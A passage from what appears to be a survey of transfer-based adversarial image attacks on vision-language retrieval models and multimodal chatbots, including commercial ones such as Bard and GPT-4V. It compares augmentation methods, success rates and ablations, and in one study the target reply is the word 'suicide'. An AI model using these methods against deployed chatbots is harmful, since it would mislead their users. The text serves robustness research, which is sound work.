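Retrieval models allow a first test of these explanations on networks trained on captions instead of class labels. Most of the studies below use the same four models: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses ResNet-101, a convolutional network. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture, in which a third network combines the outputs of the image and text encoders, but different training objectives. These studies use each model in turn as the surrogate and the other three as victims.

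The test pictures usually come from Flickr30K, which has 1,000 photographs with about five captions each. The attacker changes the picture by up to 8/255 and replaces one word in each caption. For example, "snowmobile riders" might become "bike riders". In text retrieval, the model ranks captions for a picture, and in image retrieval it ranks pictures for a caption. The success rates below are for text retrieval unless stated otherwise. An attack on text retrieval succeeds when the model ranks an incorrect caption first.

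Changing a word in the caption accounts for much of the success against CLIP. With ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the victim, changing only the caption succeeded 29.3% of the time, and changing only the image 10.7%. SGA, the attack from *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) that the later methods extend, changes both and succeeded 36.7% of the time. The image matters more when the victim is TCL, where the caption-only attack succeeded 12.6% of the time, the image-only attack 24.0% and SGA 87.9%. A higher success rate on CLIP may therefore come from a better choice of words rather than better changes to the image.

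### Why the caption has to stay true

SGA chooses a word to replace, optimises the picture against several captions at once, and then chooses the word again using the finished picture. While optimising the picture, it makes resized copies and pushes their vectors away from those of the captions.

An image of a cat keeps its class label when it is flipped, recoloured or cropped, but the same changes can make a caption false. For example, "A man in an orange hat stands to the left of a dog" is no longer true if the attacker shifts the colours, mirrors the picture or crops out the dog.

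The cosine loss does not discount copies that no longer match. Let $u$ be the vector of an altered copy and $w$ the vector of the caption, both of length 1, with cosine $c$. The gradient of the cosine with respect to $u$ is

$$w-c\,u,\qquad\text{with length }\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The length is 0.95 for a matching copy with $c=0.3$ and 1 for a mismatched copy with $c=0$. Before the gradient passes back through the encoder, the mismatched copy therefore counts slightly more than the matching one, even though a picture without the dog gives the attacker little information about how to hide the dog.

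*Set-level Guidance Attack* accordingly calls its resizing "alignment-preserving". In *GLEAM*, Liu, Ouyang and Cui (2025) attribute the poor transfer of earlier attacks to too little augmentation or to damage to the picture's overall meaning. The requirement to preserve meaning can't be very strict, though, since SIA flips and rotates parts of the picture and still helps a great deal, as the results below show.

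Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks*, measured the effect of SGA's resizing by switching it off. With ALBEF as the surrogate, resizing raised the attack success rate from 70.1% to 87.9% on TCL, from 30.6% to 36.7% on CLIP-ViT, and from 32.3% to 39.6% on CLIP-CNN. The loss and captions were the same, so these gains come from the resizing. They are much smaller on the two CLIP models, which differ most from ALBEF.

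### SA-Attack: varied captions and varied pictures

He, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SA-Attack*, argued that SGA's inputs were not varied enough, and augmented both the text and the images. Their attack keeps SGA's three stages:

1. Replace one word in each caption, using the clean picture.
2. Make four altered versions of each original and attacked caption by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. Optimise the picture against all of them.
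3. Make four SIA copies each of the clean and adversarial pictures, and choose the final word that takes the caption furthest from them.

In SA-Attack, SIA affects only the choice of words. The image attack still uses SGA's resized copies, so SA-Attack does not test whether SIA makes the perturbation transfer better.

The gains over SGA were small. Across the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim on Flickr30K, they averaged 1.9 percentage points for text retrieval and 2.4 for image retrieval. The largest gain was with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and CLIP-CNN as the victim, where the success rate rose from 39.6% to 45.7%. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, it rose only from 14.0% to 14.1%. The perturbation budget was 2/255, a quarter of that in the other studies, so the absolute rates are not comparable with theirs.

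Using more SIA copies did not help. He and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12, and described fluctuations of about 2%, as large as the average gain. From ALBEF to TCL, the success rate was 48.2% with 4 copies and 46.5% with 12, compared with 46.1% for SGA. They did not test the caption changes and SIA separately, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

### Sampling along the attack's path

Gao and colleagues looked for variety in the attack's own history. SGA makes all its copies from the current adversarial image, which the surrogate has already shaped. Their method, DRA (diverse region attack), also uses the clean picture $x$ and the previous adversarial image $x_{t-1}$. At each step, it draws five samples from the triangle between the three images:

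$$e_k=\beta_k\,x+\gamma_k\,x_{t-1}+\eta_k\,x_t,\qquad \beta_k+\gamma_k+\eta_k=1$$

Let $L$ be a loss that grows as the picture moves away from its caption. The attacker computes a trial step at every sample and keeps the sample whose step does the most damage when added to the current image:

$$p_k=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(e_k)\big),\qquad m=\arg\max_k L(x_t+p_k)$$

The attacker then makes SGA's resized copies of $e_m$, adds up their gradients, and applies the resulting step to $x_t$.

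Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in the clean picture, 206 in the previous adversarial image and 208 in the current one. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its value in the sample is 203.6. Writing $\delta_t=x_t-x$ for the perturbation shows what happened:

$$e_k=x+\gamma_k\,\delta_{t-1}+\eta_k\,\delta_t$$

The sample is the clean picture with a weakened perturbation. Like Admix, DRA mixes images, but it combines the picture only with earlier versions of itself. This adds no second subject, so the caption remains as accurate as before.

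The triangle is also rather thin, because two consecutive adversarial images differ by at most one step of 2/255 at any pixel, whereas the current image can differ from the clean one by 8/255. Late in the attack, the samples therefore differ mainly in the strength of the perturbation and much less in its pattern.

With ALBEF as the surrogate, DRA raised the success rate from SGA's 87.9% to 91.6% on TCL, from 36.7% to 46.3% on CLIP-ViT, and from 39.6% to 49.6% on CLIP-CNN. Part of this gain comes from a second change, in the last stage. SGA picks the final word by its distance from the finished adversarial image. DRA also uses the word's distances from the previous adversarial image and from the clean image, which gets 60% of the weight.

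When the ablation removed one change at a time, success on TCL fell more without the sampling, while success on the two CLIP models fell more without the new way of choosing words. The tests of the weights are consistent with this. Raising the clean picture's weight from 0.2 to 0.6, with the image attack unchanged, raised success on CLIP-ViT from about 42% to about 46%, but on TCL by only about one point. Varying the number of samples between three and seven made little difference on any victim model. So against CLIP, where DRA's gain over SGA was largest, the more varied path probably accounts for less than half of the gain.

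#### Later versions of the path

*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extended DRA with a method called SA-AET. According to *On Success and Simplicity*, SA-AET samples from triangles of clean, past and current images, and compares images and captions in a reduced space that leaves out redundant dimensions. It reached 55.6% when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, about nine points more than DRA.

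RAO is a newer attack that varies the direction of the step as well as the picture. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, store the gradient from every earlier step and combine them with random weights that add up to 1:

$$\hat g=\sum_{q=1}^{t}\mu_q\,g_q,\qquad \sum_{q=1}^{t}\mu_q=1$$

RAO draws one set of weights from a uniform distribution. These are never negative, so each combined value lies between the smallest and largest stored gradients. It draws another set from a bell curve, which can include negative weights. If a pixel's two stored gradients are 2 and 4, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 5, which is outside their range. RAO tries a step in each resulting direction and keeps the new image if its attack loss is higher than the unperturbed picture's, a test that is easy to pass once the attack is under way.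 It then computes a gradient at every image it kept and adds up the signs of these gradients.

Shen and colleagues prove that this reduces the average interaction between pixels compared with ordinary iteration. Their proof, like earlier proofs about interactions, leaves out the sign and clipping operations. They report that RAO had the highest average transfer among the attacks they compared. But RAO also crops, shifts and resizes the picture, adds noise, and searches more widely for replacement words, so its overall lead doesn't show how much the new directions contribute.

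### SIA and longer runs

*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects most clearly. It introduces an attack called SADCA, which takes 50 steps on the image. For a fair comparison, it gives the older attacks SGA and SA-AET 50 steps instead of 10 and adds SIA, this time to the image attack. The supplement reports the two changes separately. The arrows in this table run from surrogate to victim.

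| Attack | Steps | ALBEF → TCL | ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 10 | 87.9% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 39.9% |
| SGA | 50 | 84.2% | 36.5% | 21.2% | 38.2% |
| SGA with SIA | 10 | 94.1% | 53.8% | 44.9% | 46.5% |
| SGA with SIA | 50 | 99.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| SA-AET | 10 | 96.4% | 57.2% | 36.6% | 54.1% |
| SA-AET | 50 | 98.6% | 62.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |
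| SA-AET with SIA | 10 | 95.2% | 66.2% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| SA-AET with SIA | 50 | 99.6% | 76.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% |

Extra steps lowered SGA's success for all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. With SIA added, extra steps raised it for ten pairs and lowered it only slightly for the other two. The overfitting explanation predicts this pattern. SA-AET benefited from a longer run without SIA, which suggests that its more varied path also limits overfitting.

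SIA and the varied path seem to help in different ways, because each still helps when the other is used. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF at 50 steps, SIA added 33 points to both SGA and SA-AET, and switching from SGA to SA-AET added 24 points without SIA and 25 with it. From ALBEF to CLIP-CNN, the gains overlap a little more, with SIA adding 18 points to SGA and 14 to SA-AET. SA-AET's gain over SGA also includes the effects of its reduced space and its choice of words, which these results don't separate from the effect of its path.

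Extra computation is unlikely to explain SIA's gain. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA took 0.83 hours. With SIA and five times as many steps, it took 3.95 hours, slightly less than five times as long, so SIA seems to have needed few gradients beyond those SGA already computed for its resized copies.

### How much of SADCA's gain comes from its loss?

SADCA changes the loss as well as the augmentation. SGA only pushes the picture away from its own captions. SADCA also pulls it towards 20 randomly chosen captions of other pictures. With $c_m$ for the picture's own captions and $n_k$ for the others, the attacker minimises

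$$\sum_{m}\cos\big(E(x_t),c_m\big)-0.2\sum_{k=1}^{20}\cos\big(E(x_t),n_k\big).$$

The wrong captions have a total weight of 4, compared with 5 for the picture's own captions when it has five. SADCA also alternates five times between changing the words and updating the picture in ten steps, so each update uses the latest version of the other input.

SADCA augments the picture with ten random crops per step, each covering 40% to 80% of its area. It enlarges each crop and then applies a random change, such as a rotation, a flip or a shift in brightness. SADCA also joins pairs of captions of the same picture into longer ones, which describe more of what a crop might show. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary image transformations ignore the match between picture and text, and that theirs add variety while preserving that match.

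To test this, they kept SADCA's loss and back-and-forth updates but replaced its augmentation with DI, SIA or BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks. The table gives the average success on the three victims for each surrogate. Its first two columns of figures show the older attacks with SIA and 50 steps.

| Surrogate | SGA, SIA | SA-AET, SIA | SADCA loss, DI | SADCA loss, SIA | SADCA loss, BSR | Full SADCA |
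|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 68.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 81.1% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| TCL | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| CLIP-ViT | 66.9% | 84.4% | 59.6% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| CLIP-CNN | 30.3% | 51.1% | 36.7% | 55.6% | 50.2% | 60.7% |

With SIA as the augmentation in both cases, switching from SGA to SADCA's loss adds 12 to 25 points. Replacing SIA with SADCA's own augmentation adds another 4 to 7. The new augmentation therefore accounts for less than half of SADCA's advantage over SGA.

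That larger share includes the effects of the loss, the repeated rounds of word changes, and SADCA's use of momentum where SGA uses plain iteration. The smaller share reflects the joined captions as well as image augmentation, because the swap also removes those captions.

SADCA's lead over SA-AET, by contrast, depends entirely on its augmentation when ALBEF or TCL is the surrogate. When both attacks used SIA, SA-AET did slightly better than SADCA's loss function with those two surrogates, almost equally well with CLIP-ViT, and worse with CLIP-CNN. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SADCA's lead also shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.9 on MSCOCO, a larger test set of 5,000 images. SADCA was much faster, though, taking 4.4 hours on ALBEF against SA-AET's 11.1.

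Which augmentation works best depends on the surrogate. With ALBEF, DI almost matched SIA on average and did slightly better on both CLIP victims, even though SIA was far ahead in the main classifier benchmark. With CLIP-ViT, DI was 25 points behind SIA. With TCL, BSR slightly outperformed SADCA's own augmentation, even though shuffling image blocks disrupts the spatial relations that a caption may describe. The published comparison doesn't give the number of copies used for DI, SIA or BSR, and the original DI uses only one, so unequal averaging may explain some of these gaps. The comparison also has no row without augmentation, so it doesn't show how much augmentation adds to SADCA in total.

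*On Success and Simplicity* questions whether complicated losses help transfer. It found that using other image-caption pairs to push images away from their own captions mainly improved success on the surrogate, with little or no gain in transfer. It also removed SGA's last stage, arguing that choosing the words a second time overfits the surrogate. The simplified attack, SimVLA, beat the best earlier method by 8.0 to 14.7 points on Flickr30K and took about 36% as long. However, SADCA transfers well even though it uses other pairs and chooses words five times.

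The two results do not necessarily conflict. SimVLA combines an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss with a better way of finding the most important word, while SADCA uses strong augmentation to limit overfitting. A contrastive loss may help only when something else keeps the attack from overfitting to the surrogate. Testing SADCA's loss without augmentation on several surrogates would help settle this.

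### Letting the attack choose its transformations

SIA, BSR and SADCA choose their transformations at random from a fixed set. L2T, an attack on classifiers by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), instead learns which transformations to use. *Transform to Transfer* (CVPR 2026) takes a similar approach against retrieval models. Its attack, TTA, learns which transformations to combine and uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between a baseline image and the current one.

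Paper Notes' *Transform to Transfer*, an online summary of the paper, describes the method in more detail. TTA divides the picture into blocks and applies two transformations in a row to each. Each way of dividing the picture and each transformation has a probability, and the attacker raises the probabilities of those that increase the loss. Each step uses 30 transformed copies, plus several resized ones. The attacker learns the probabilities separately for each picture, on the grounds that no single combination suits them all.

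The integrated gradient in TTA takes one point from each transformed copy instead of many points along one path. For a pixel value $x_i$ and baseline $B_i$, the summary gives it as

$$(x_i-B_i)\cdot\frac1{30}\sum_{w=1}^{30}\frac{\partial L(o_w(x))}{\partial x_i},$$

where $o_w$ is the transformation for copy $w$. The second factor is the familiar average over altered copies. If the baseline is a black image, the first factor is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of the average. An attack that keeps only the sign at each step would then move every non-black pixel value in the same direction as ordinary augmentation. The integrated gradients can add more than this only if the attack uses the gradient's size, for example through momentum, or a different baseline.

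The success rates are high. The supplement to *Transform to Transfer* uses Li and colleagues' budget and ten steps to compare TTA with LSSA, an attack from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) that shuffles parts of the image and samples around it.

| Surrogate → victim | LSSA | SADCA | TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 53.3% | 81.1% | 92.3% |
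| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 56.5% | 85.4% | 93.4% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 46.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 31.4% | 49.4% | 55.2% |

The SADCA figures come from Li and colleagues' paper, but the two papers report the same rates for SGA on these pairs, so the comparison should be reasonably fair. TTA did better on three of the four pairs and SADCA on the fourth. The difference is larger under a stricter test, which counts an attack as successful only if no correct caption appears in the top ten. On that test, TTA succeeded 78.7% of the time from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, and SADCA 55.1%.

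The evidence on what causes TTA's gain is weaker. Paper Notes attributes more of the gain to the learned transformations than to the integrated gradients, but it bases this on a variant that it describes as lacking the integrated gradients, which would support the opposite conclusion. TTA also chooses replacement words differently from SGA, which could also raise success on CLIP.

### The picture without the changed caption

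A captioning test removes the influence of the replaced words, because the victim receives only a picture. Several of the papers optimised pictures from MSCOCO on ALBEF and gave them to BLIP, a model that writes captions. They scored BLIP's captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones written by people, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIDEr score of BLIP's captions |
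|---|---|
| None | 133.3 |
| SGA | 91.4 |
| DRA | 88.3 |
| SA-AET | 65.7 |
| LSSA | 63.4 |
| SADCA | 50.3 |
| TTA | 28.5 |

DRA lowered the score by only three points more than SGA, which fits the evidence that much of its gain on CLIP came from its changes to the text. The images from SA-AET, SADCA and TTA lowered the score far more, so these attacks improved the images as well as the choice of words. BLIP and ALBEF share several developers and may be more alike than ALBEF and CLIP, which would make transfer between BLIP and ALBEF easier.

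## How much does each method add against open multimodal chatbots?

The BLIP captioning test showed that images optimised on a retrieval model can also mislead a model that writes text. Getting a chatbot to produce one particular word is harder, because the change has to survive the vision encoder, the connecting module and the language model. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Attack for Bad and Good*, ran the widest comparison of augmentations on this task. (The paper has also appeared as *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*.)

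The comparison uses one fixed attack and changes only the augmentation. The attack uses the output-text loss, with the single word "suicide" as the target reply and "describe the image." as the question. It runs for 1,000 iterations without momentum on each of 300 MSCOCO photographs, with the usual budget of 16/255. At a step size of 1/255, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in 16 steps. The other 984 steps only rearrange the perturbation, giving it ample opportunity to overfit the surrogate.

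Images made on InstructBLIP-7B were tested on eight victim models: four versions of BLIP-2, two of InstructBLIP and two of MiniGPT-4. Images made on LLaVA-1.5-7B were tested on two other versions of LLaVA-1.5 and three of LLaVA-1.6. These are all older open models, released in 2023 or early 2024. The table shows the average share of replies that contained the word.

| Augmentation | InstructBLIP surrogate, 8 victims | LLaVA-1.5 surrogate, 5 victims |
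|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| SI | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| Second picture pasted in as a patch | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Brightness change | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| TI | 27.8% | 13.5% |
| Admix | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| SIA | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| DI | 30.2% | 15.6% |
| Printed words | 48.9% | 18.0% |

DI and TI help against chatbots, as they do against classifiers. Both raised the success rate on all 13 victims. On average, DI added about 14 points and TI about 12 with either surrogate. The relative gain was much larger with LLaVA as the surrogate, where the plain attack hardly ever worked and DI made it more than eight times as successful.

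SI's benefit on classifiers does not carry over to chatbots. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, it did worse than the plain attack on seven victims and tied on the eighth, and with LLaVA it made no real difference. Dimming itself is probably not the cause, since the separate brightness change helped with both surrogates. One possible reason is that SI uses only five fixed brightness levels. That may be enough variety for ten steps on a classifier, but over 1,000 steps an image can overfit five fixed copies much as it overfits one. This would explain why SI failed to help, but not why it did harm with InstructBLIP. The harm may come from the darkest copies, if they are almost too dark for the surrogate to process. Both explanations are guesses, because Cheng and colleagues did not try fewer or milder brightness levels.

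SIA also lost the large lead it had on classifiers, and the number of copies used per step may be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues do not report that number for any method, but they used 24 hours of GPU time for 300 images, or roughly 0.29 seconds per step. With the 20 copies of the original SIA, the same job would have taken nearly three weeks. SIA probably ran with one copy, in which case its noisy gradients could average out only from step to step.

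The methods in the middle of the table are too close to rank. With 300 images, a success rate of 30% on one victim has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and only 2.4 points separate DI from TI in the InstructBLIP column. The order also changes from victim to victim. On BLIP-2 with the smaller Flan-T5 language model, for instance, TI reached 24.9% and DI 20.3%.

Some differences between the columns are too large to be noise. Admix matched DI on average when InstructBLIP was the surrogate, but beat it on all five victims when LLaVA was. Printed words did far better than every other method in the first column but worse than Admix in the second. The best augmentation may depend on the surrogate, but each surrogate was tested on its own set of victims, so the victims could explain the differences instead.

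With LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, DI averaged 5% on the two LLaVA-1.5 victims and 22% on the three LLaVA-1.6 ones, while the plain attack scored about 2% on both groups. LLaVA-1.6 may be easier to attack with DI because it examines enlarged sections of a picture as well as the whole, so an image that already works at several sizes and positions could be more effective against it.

### Printing words on the picture

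Cheng and colleagues' own augmentation is the most successful in the first column. At each step, the attacker draws random words from a list of 68,250 taken from Open English WordNet, a dictionary database, prints them on a copy of the current image, and computes the gradient from that copy. The image sent to the victim model has no visible writing.

Chatbots read text in pictures, and a printed word can pull the description away from what the picture shows. If a photograph of a cat has "table" printed across it, the surrogate may mention a table. The perturbation has to produce the chosen reply despite the printed word, which changes at each step.

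Printing three words per step worked better than printing one. Nouns and verbs did about equally well, and adjectives slightly worse, but all three word types beat the plain attack.

Cheng and colleagues argue from their results that augmentations that add meaning (Admix, the pasted patch and printed words) tend to help more than those that only change pixels (DI, TI, SI, SIA and brightness). They also cite an analysis of the vision encoder's vectors, in which the two groups moved the picture's vector in different directions.

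The success rates only weakly support this claim. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the three methods that add meaning averaged 34% and the five pixel methods averaged 25%. But the whole gap comes from printed words, the best method in the first group, and SI, the worst in the second. Without those two, the averages are 27% and 28%.

DI is the clearest counterexample, because it adds only a black border to the picture yet beat the pasted patch on ten of the 13 victims. It also beat Admix on six of the eight victims in the first column and tied on another. On the three LLaVA-1.6 models, DI matched printed words, at 22% each.

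The results on the two MiniGPT-4 victim models fit the claim better. Printed words averaged 26% there and the pasted patch 18%, while no pixel method exceeded 14% on either model. Yet Admix, which also adds a second picture, reached only 10%, perhaps because its faint overlay adds too little meaning. That would not explain the LLaVA-1.6 results, where Admix did best of all the methods and only SI did worse than the pasted patch.

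Printed words could also help for reasons unrelated to what they mean. Suppose the letters completely cover the pixels underneath. Let $m$ be 1 at covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $c$ be the colour of the letters. The copy and its gradient are then

$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot c,\qquad \nabla_x L(f(T(x)))=(1-m)\odot G(T(x)).$$

The gradient is zero under the letters, so those pixels don't change in that step. Printing words therefore acts partly as a random mask, and the perturbation has to work with different parts covered each time. Randomly removing patches, which adds no meaning to the image, was part of the best combination on classifiers in TA-Bench.

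Printing meaningless strings such as "xqv", or blank boxes of the same size, would separate the effect of masking from the effect of the words. If boxes worked as well as words, masking would be enough. If meaningless strings worked as well as words but boxes did not, the presence of writing would matter more than its meaning. Cheng and colleagues varied the number and type of words but report neither control. Verbs worked as well as nouns, which is weak evidence against the importance of meaning, since nouns more often name something that could appear in a photograph.

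It therefore seems safer to say that printed words are an unusually good augmentation for making some chatbots output a chosen word. Even this depends on the measure, since the simple pasted patch did about as well when the chosen reply was "unknown" and Cheng and colleagues graded replies with CLIPScore.

### Asking the question in other words

An attacker who optimises an image for the prompt "describe the image." cannot know how a user will phrase the request. Cheng and colleagues tested the same kinds of image with 100 variants of this prompt written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from "Report on the contents of the visual" to "Limn the visual narrative".

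Changing the wording had little effect on the averages. With InstructBLIP as the surrogate, the average fell from 48.9% to 44.9% for printed words, from 30.2% to 29.1% for DI and from 16.3% to 15.3% for the plain attack. No other method's average changed by more than three points. With LLaVA as the surrogate, no average changed by more than one point. Augmentation therefore adds about as much when the wording changes as when it stays the same.

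Most of the decline came from the two InstructBLIP victims. On the version with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, the figure for printed words fell from 66.1% to 50.5%. InstructBLIP might well be more sensitive to wording because its connecting module, unlike BLIP-2's, takes the question as input when it extracts information from the picture.

However, the results for these two victims do not look stable. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues applied a blur with a width of only 0.1 pixels and asked the original question again. DI's success on the smaller InstructBLIP victim fell from 41.5% to 12.6%, while its rates on the six BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 victims moved by less than three points. A blur that small leaves a picture practically unchanged, so something other than the image must have differed between the runs.

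Leaving out both InstructBLIP victims does not change the main findings. On the remaining six, the plain attack averaged 13.5%, SI 9.1%, DI 28.0% and printed words 44.6%. Rewording the questions had almost no effect on either of the last two results, with DI at 29.6% and printed words at 43.8%.

All 100 variants in the test are requests for a description, so it covers only a narrow kind of change. The chosen word may not appear in answers to other questions, such as "How many people are there?" or "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" Cheng and colleagues also optimised images with a different captioning question at each step, and adding printed words still raised success on all 13 victims. Varying the text and varying the picture therefore seem to help separately.

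### Victims with the surrogate's own vision encoder

InstructBLIP and all eight victims in the first column use the same type of vision encoder, a large version of CLIP called EVA-CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 and all five victims in the second column also share a type of encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels. Each surrogate differs from its victims mainly in the language model and, in some cases, the connecting module.

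Cheng and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most open chatbots used one of a few encoders, so an attacker had a good chance of picking the right one. But it means the table measures transfer across the later parts of a chatbot. An augmentation that helps there might help less when the victim uses a different encoder from the surrogate's, or it might help more, because overfitting to the surrogate's encoder would then hurt transfer more.

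*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the encoder strongly affects transfer. It put various encoders, all trained to resist adversarial images, into LLaVA and tested how well untargeted attacks transferred between them. The attacks transferred well between encoders of the same family and poorly between families, even though the language model was the same.

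The problem also appears with ordinary chatbots. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and half the usual budget, and counted an attack as successful when a judge model found the caption sufficiently damaged. VT-Attack, an existing method that disrupts the encoder's output for each part of the picture, succeeded 46.0% of the time on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder. It succeeded 31.4% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 31.6% on InternVL3, which use different encoders.

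Using several surrogates reduces the risk of choosing the wrong encoder. When Cheng and colleagues optimised each image on InstructBLIP and LLaVA together, printed words still improved the attack on 12 of the 13 victims, so augmentation remains useful with a second surrogate. However, every victim again shared an encoder type with one of the two surrogates.

### What is known about newer open models

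Newer open chatbots are still vulnerable to transfer attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) tested targeted feature-matching attacks on six of them, with 7 to 78 billion parameters. M-Attack's success rate ranged from 43.1% on InternVL3-78B to 66.6% on LLaVA-1.6-13B. M-Attack-v2, which averages gradients over several crops per step instead of using one, reached 65.3% and 81.7% on the same two models. Across all six, it beat M-Attack by an average of 18 percentage points.

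That gain is what one would expect if averaging over more copies removes noise. But M-Attack-v2 also changes how the attack uses target images, so the extra crops may not account for all of it. Wang and colleagues' attack includes a step that starts with a coarse version of the target image and gradually restores detail. Removing this step lowered success from 92% to 88% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 94% to 93% on LLaVA-1.6-13B, but with only 100 image pairs, neither difference is reliable.

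A revised version of *S4ST* (2024) also tests a targeted attack based mainly on resizing, combined with TI and momentum. Its success rate averaged 67% on the still newer Qwen3-VL-8B and 60% on Janus Pro 7B, compared with 56% and 44% for CFM-RDI, an earlier attack that also used TI and momentum. With an ensemble, S4ST's rates rose to about 88% on both models. These comparisons are also between complete attacks, so they do not show how much resizing alone adds.

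*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* gives a cleaner comparison because it held the surrogate, budget and number of steps fixed and used 20 copies for every main augmentation. The attack was untargeted, and the surrogate was ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier. The victims included one open chatbot, Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model. PIA, the paper's new method, moves the corners of the picture at random, so some copies are only shifted and others look tilted. SID resizes the picture to various scales and blends parts of it. PIA-Mix uses PIA for about half of its copies and SID for the rest.

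The researchers asked Qwen2-VL two questions about each of 100 images. The first was whether the image showed the correct label, and "No" counted as a successful attack. The second was what the main object was, and Claude 3.5 judged the answer. The transformer figures in this table are averages over the four transformer classifiers the researchers tested.

| Augmentation | Transformer classifiers | Qwen2-VL, yes or no | Qwen2-VL, open question | Open question, with DI and TI added |
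|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 53.1% | 83% | 70% | 73% |
| BSR | 55.4% | 80% | 69% | 71% |
| SID | 65.1% | 85% | 72% | 74% |
| PIA | 66.4% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| PIA-Mix | 71.5% | 89% | 79% | 81% |

The ranking on Qwen2-VL is nearly the same as on the classifiers, but the differences between methods are smaller. PIA-Mix beat SIA by 18 points on the transformer classifiers and by only 6 to 9 points on the chatbot. Adding DI and TI helped all five methods on both questions, by one to five points. Each rate has a standard error of roughly three to five points, so the consistent improvement across methods and questions is more informative than any single gain.

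The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because the table has no row for clean images or for the attack without augmentation. ImageNet's labels are often very specific, so a chatbot that calls a clean picture of a Norwich terrier "a dog" could fail the open question without any attack. Augmentations that worked better against classifiers also tended to work better against Qwen2-VL, but the results can't show how many points augmentation added in total.

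Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in a small test. They added PatchOut, which updates the perturbation in only a random selection of the image's patches at each step, to PNA, an attack designed for vision transformers. This lowered success from 22.6% to 17.6% on LLaVA, from 22.6% to 19.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 18.8% to 13.4% on InternVL3. They suggest that skipping patches leaves the perturbation too sparse on the parts of the image that the chatbot needs for its description. But PNA was among the weakest attacks they compared, and the perturbation budget was only 8/255, so random masking might still help a stronger attack or one with a larger budget.

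## How much does each method add against closed commercial chatbots?

In the widest comparison on open chatbots, every victim shared a type of vision encoder with its surrogate. An attacker can't ensure such a match for a commercial chatbot, because the company keeps the encoder private. Transfer attacks on these chatbots often succeed anyway. However, most studies test a complete attack whose surrogates, loss and augmentation all differ from those of earlier attacks, and only a few experiments change the augmentation alone.

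### SSA against Google's Bard

An early attack on a commercial chatbot came from Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They combined SSA, which rescales the image's frequencies at random, with the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for a flat region of the loss that several surrogates share. The attack was untargeted. It pushed the picture's vectors away from those of the clean picture in three encoders, taken from a ViT classifier, CLIP and BLIP-2:

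$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{3}\lVert E_m(x+\delta)-E_m(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The team tested 100 images on Bard in September 2023, with the usual budget of 16/255, and counted an attack as successful only when Bard misidentified the main object. The attack succeeded on 22% of the images, and Bard refused to describe another 5%. Bard made no such mistakes on the clean images. The same adversarial images fooled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Bing Chat also refused 30% of them.

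Dong and colleagues also tried the output-text loss with three open chatbots as surrogates, but it succeeded on Bard only 10% of the time. They suggest that commercial and open chatbots have similar vision encoders but very different language models, so an attack on the encoder transfers better.

Every one of these attacks used SSA, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The only ablation used 20 pictures and varied the surrogate encoders. The attack fooled Bard on at most one picture with a single encoder, two or three pictures with two encoders, and four pictures with all three. SSA was therefore of little use here without a varied set of surrogates.

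SSA did much worse as a targeted attack. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded on 9% of images on GPT-4o, 4% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5, compared with 95%, 78% and 29% for M-Attack. The two attacks used different surrogates, so these figures don't show whether SSA or cropping works better.

### M-Attack and the size of the crop

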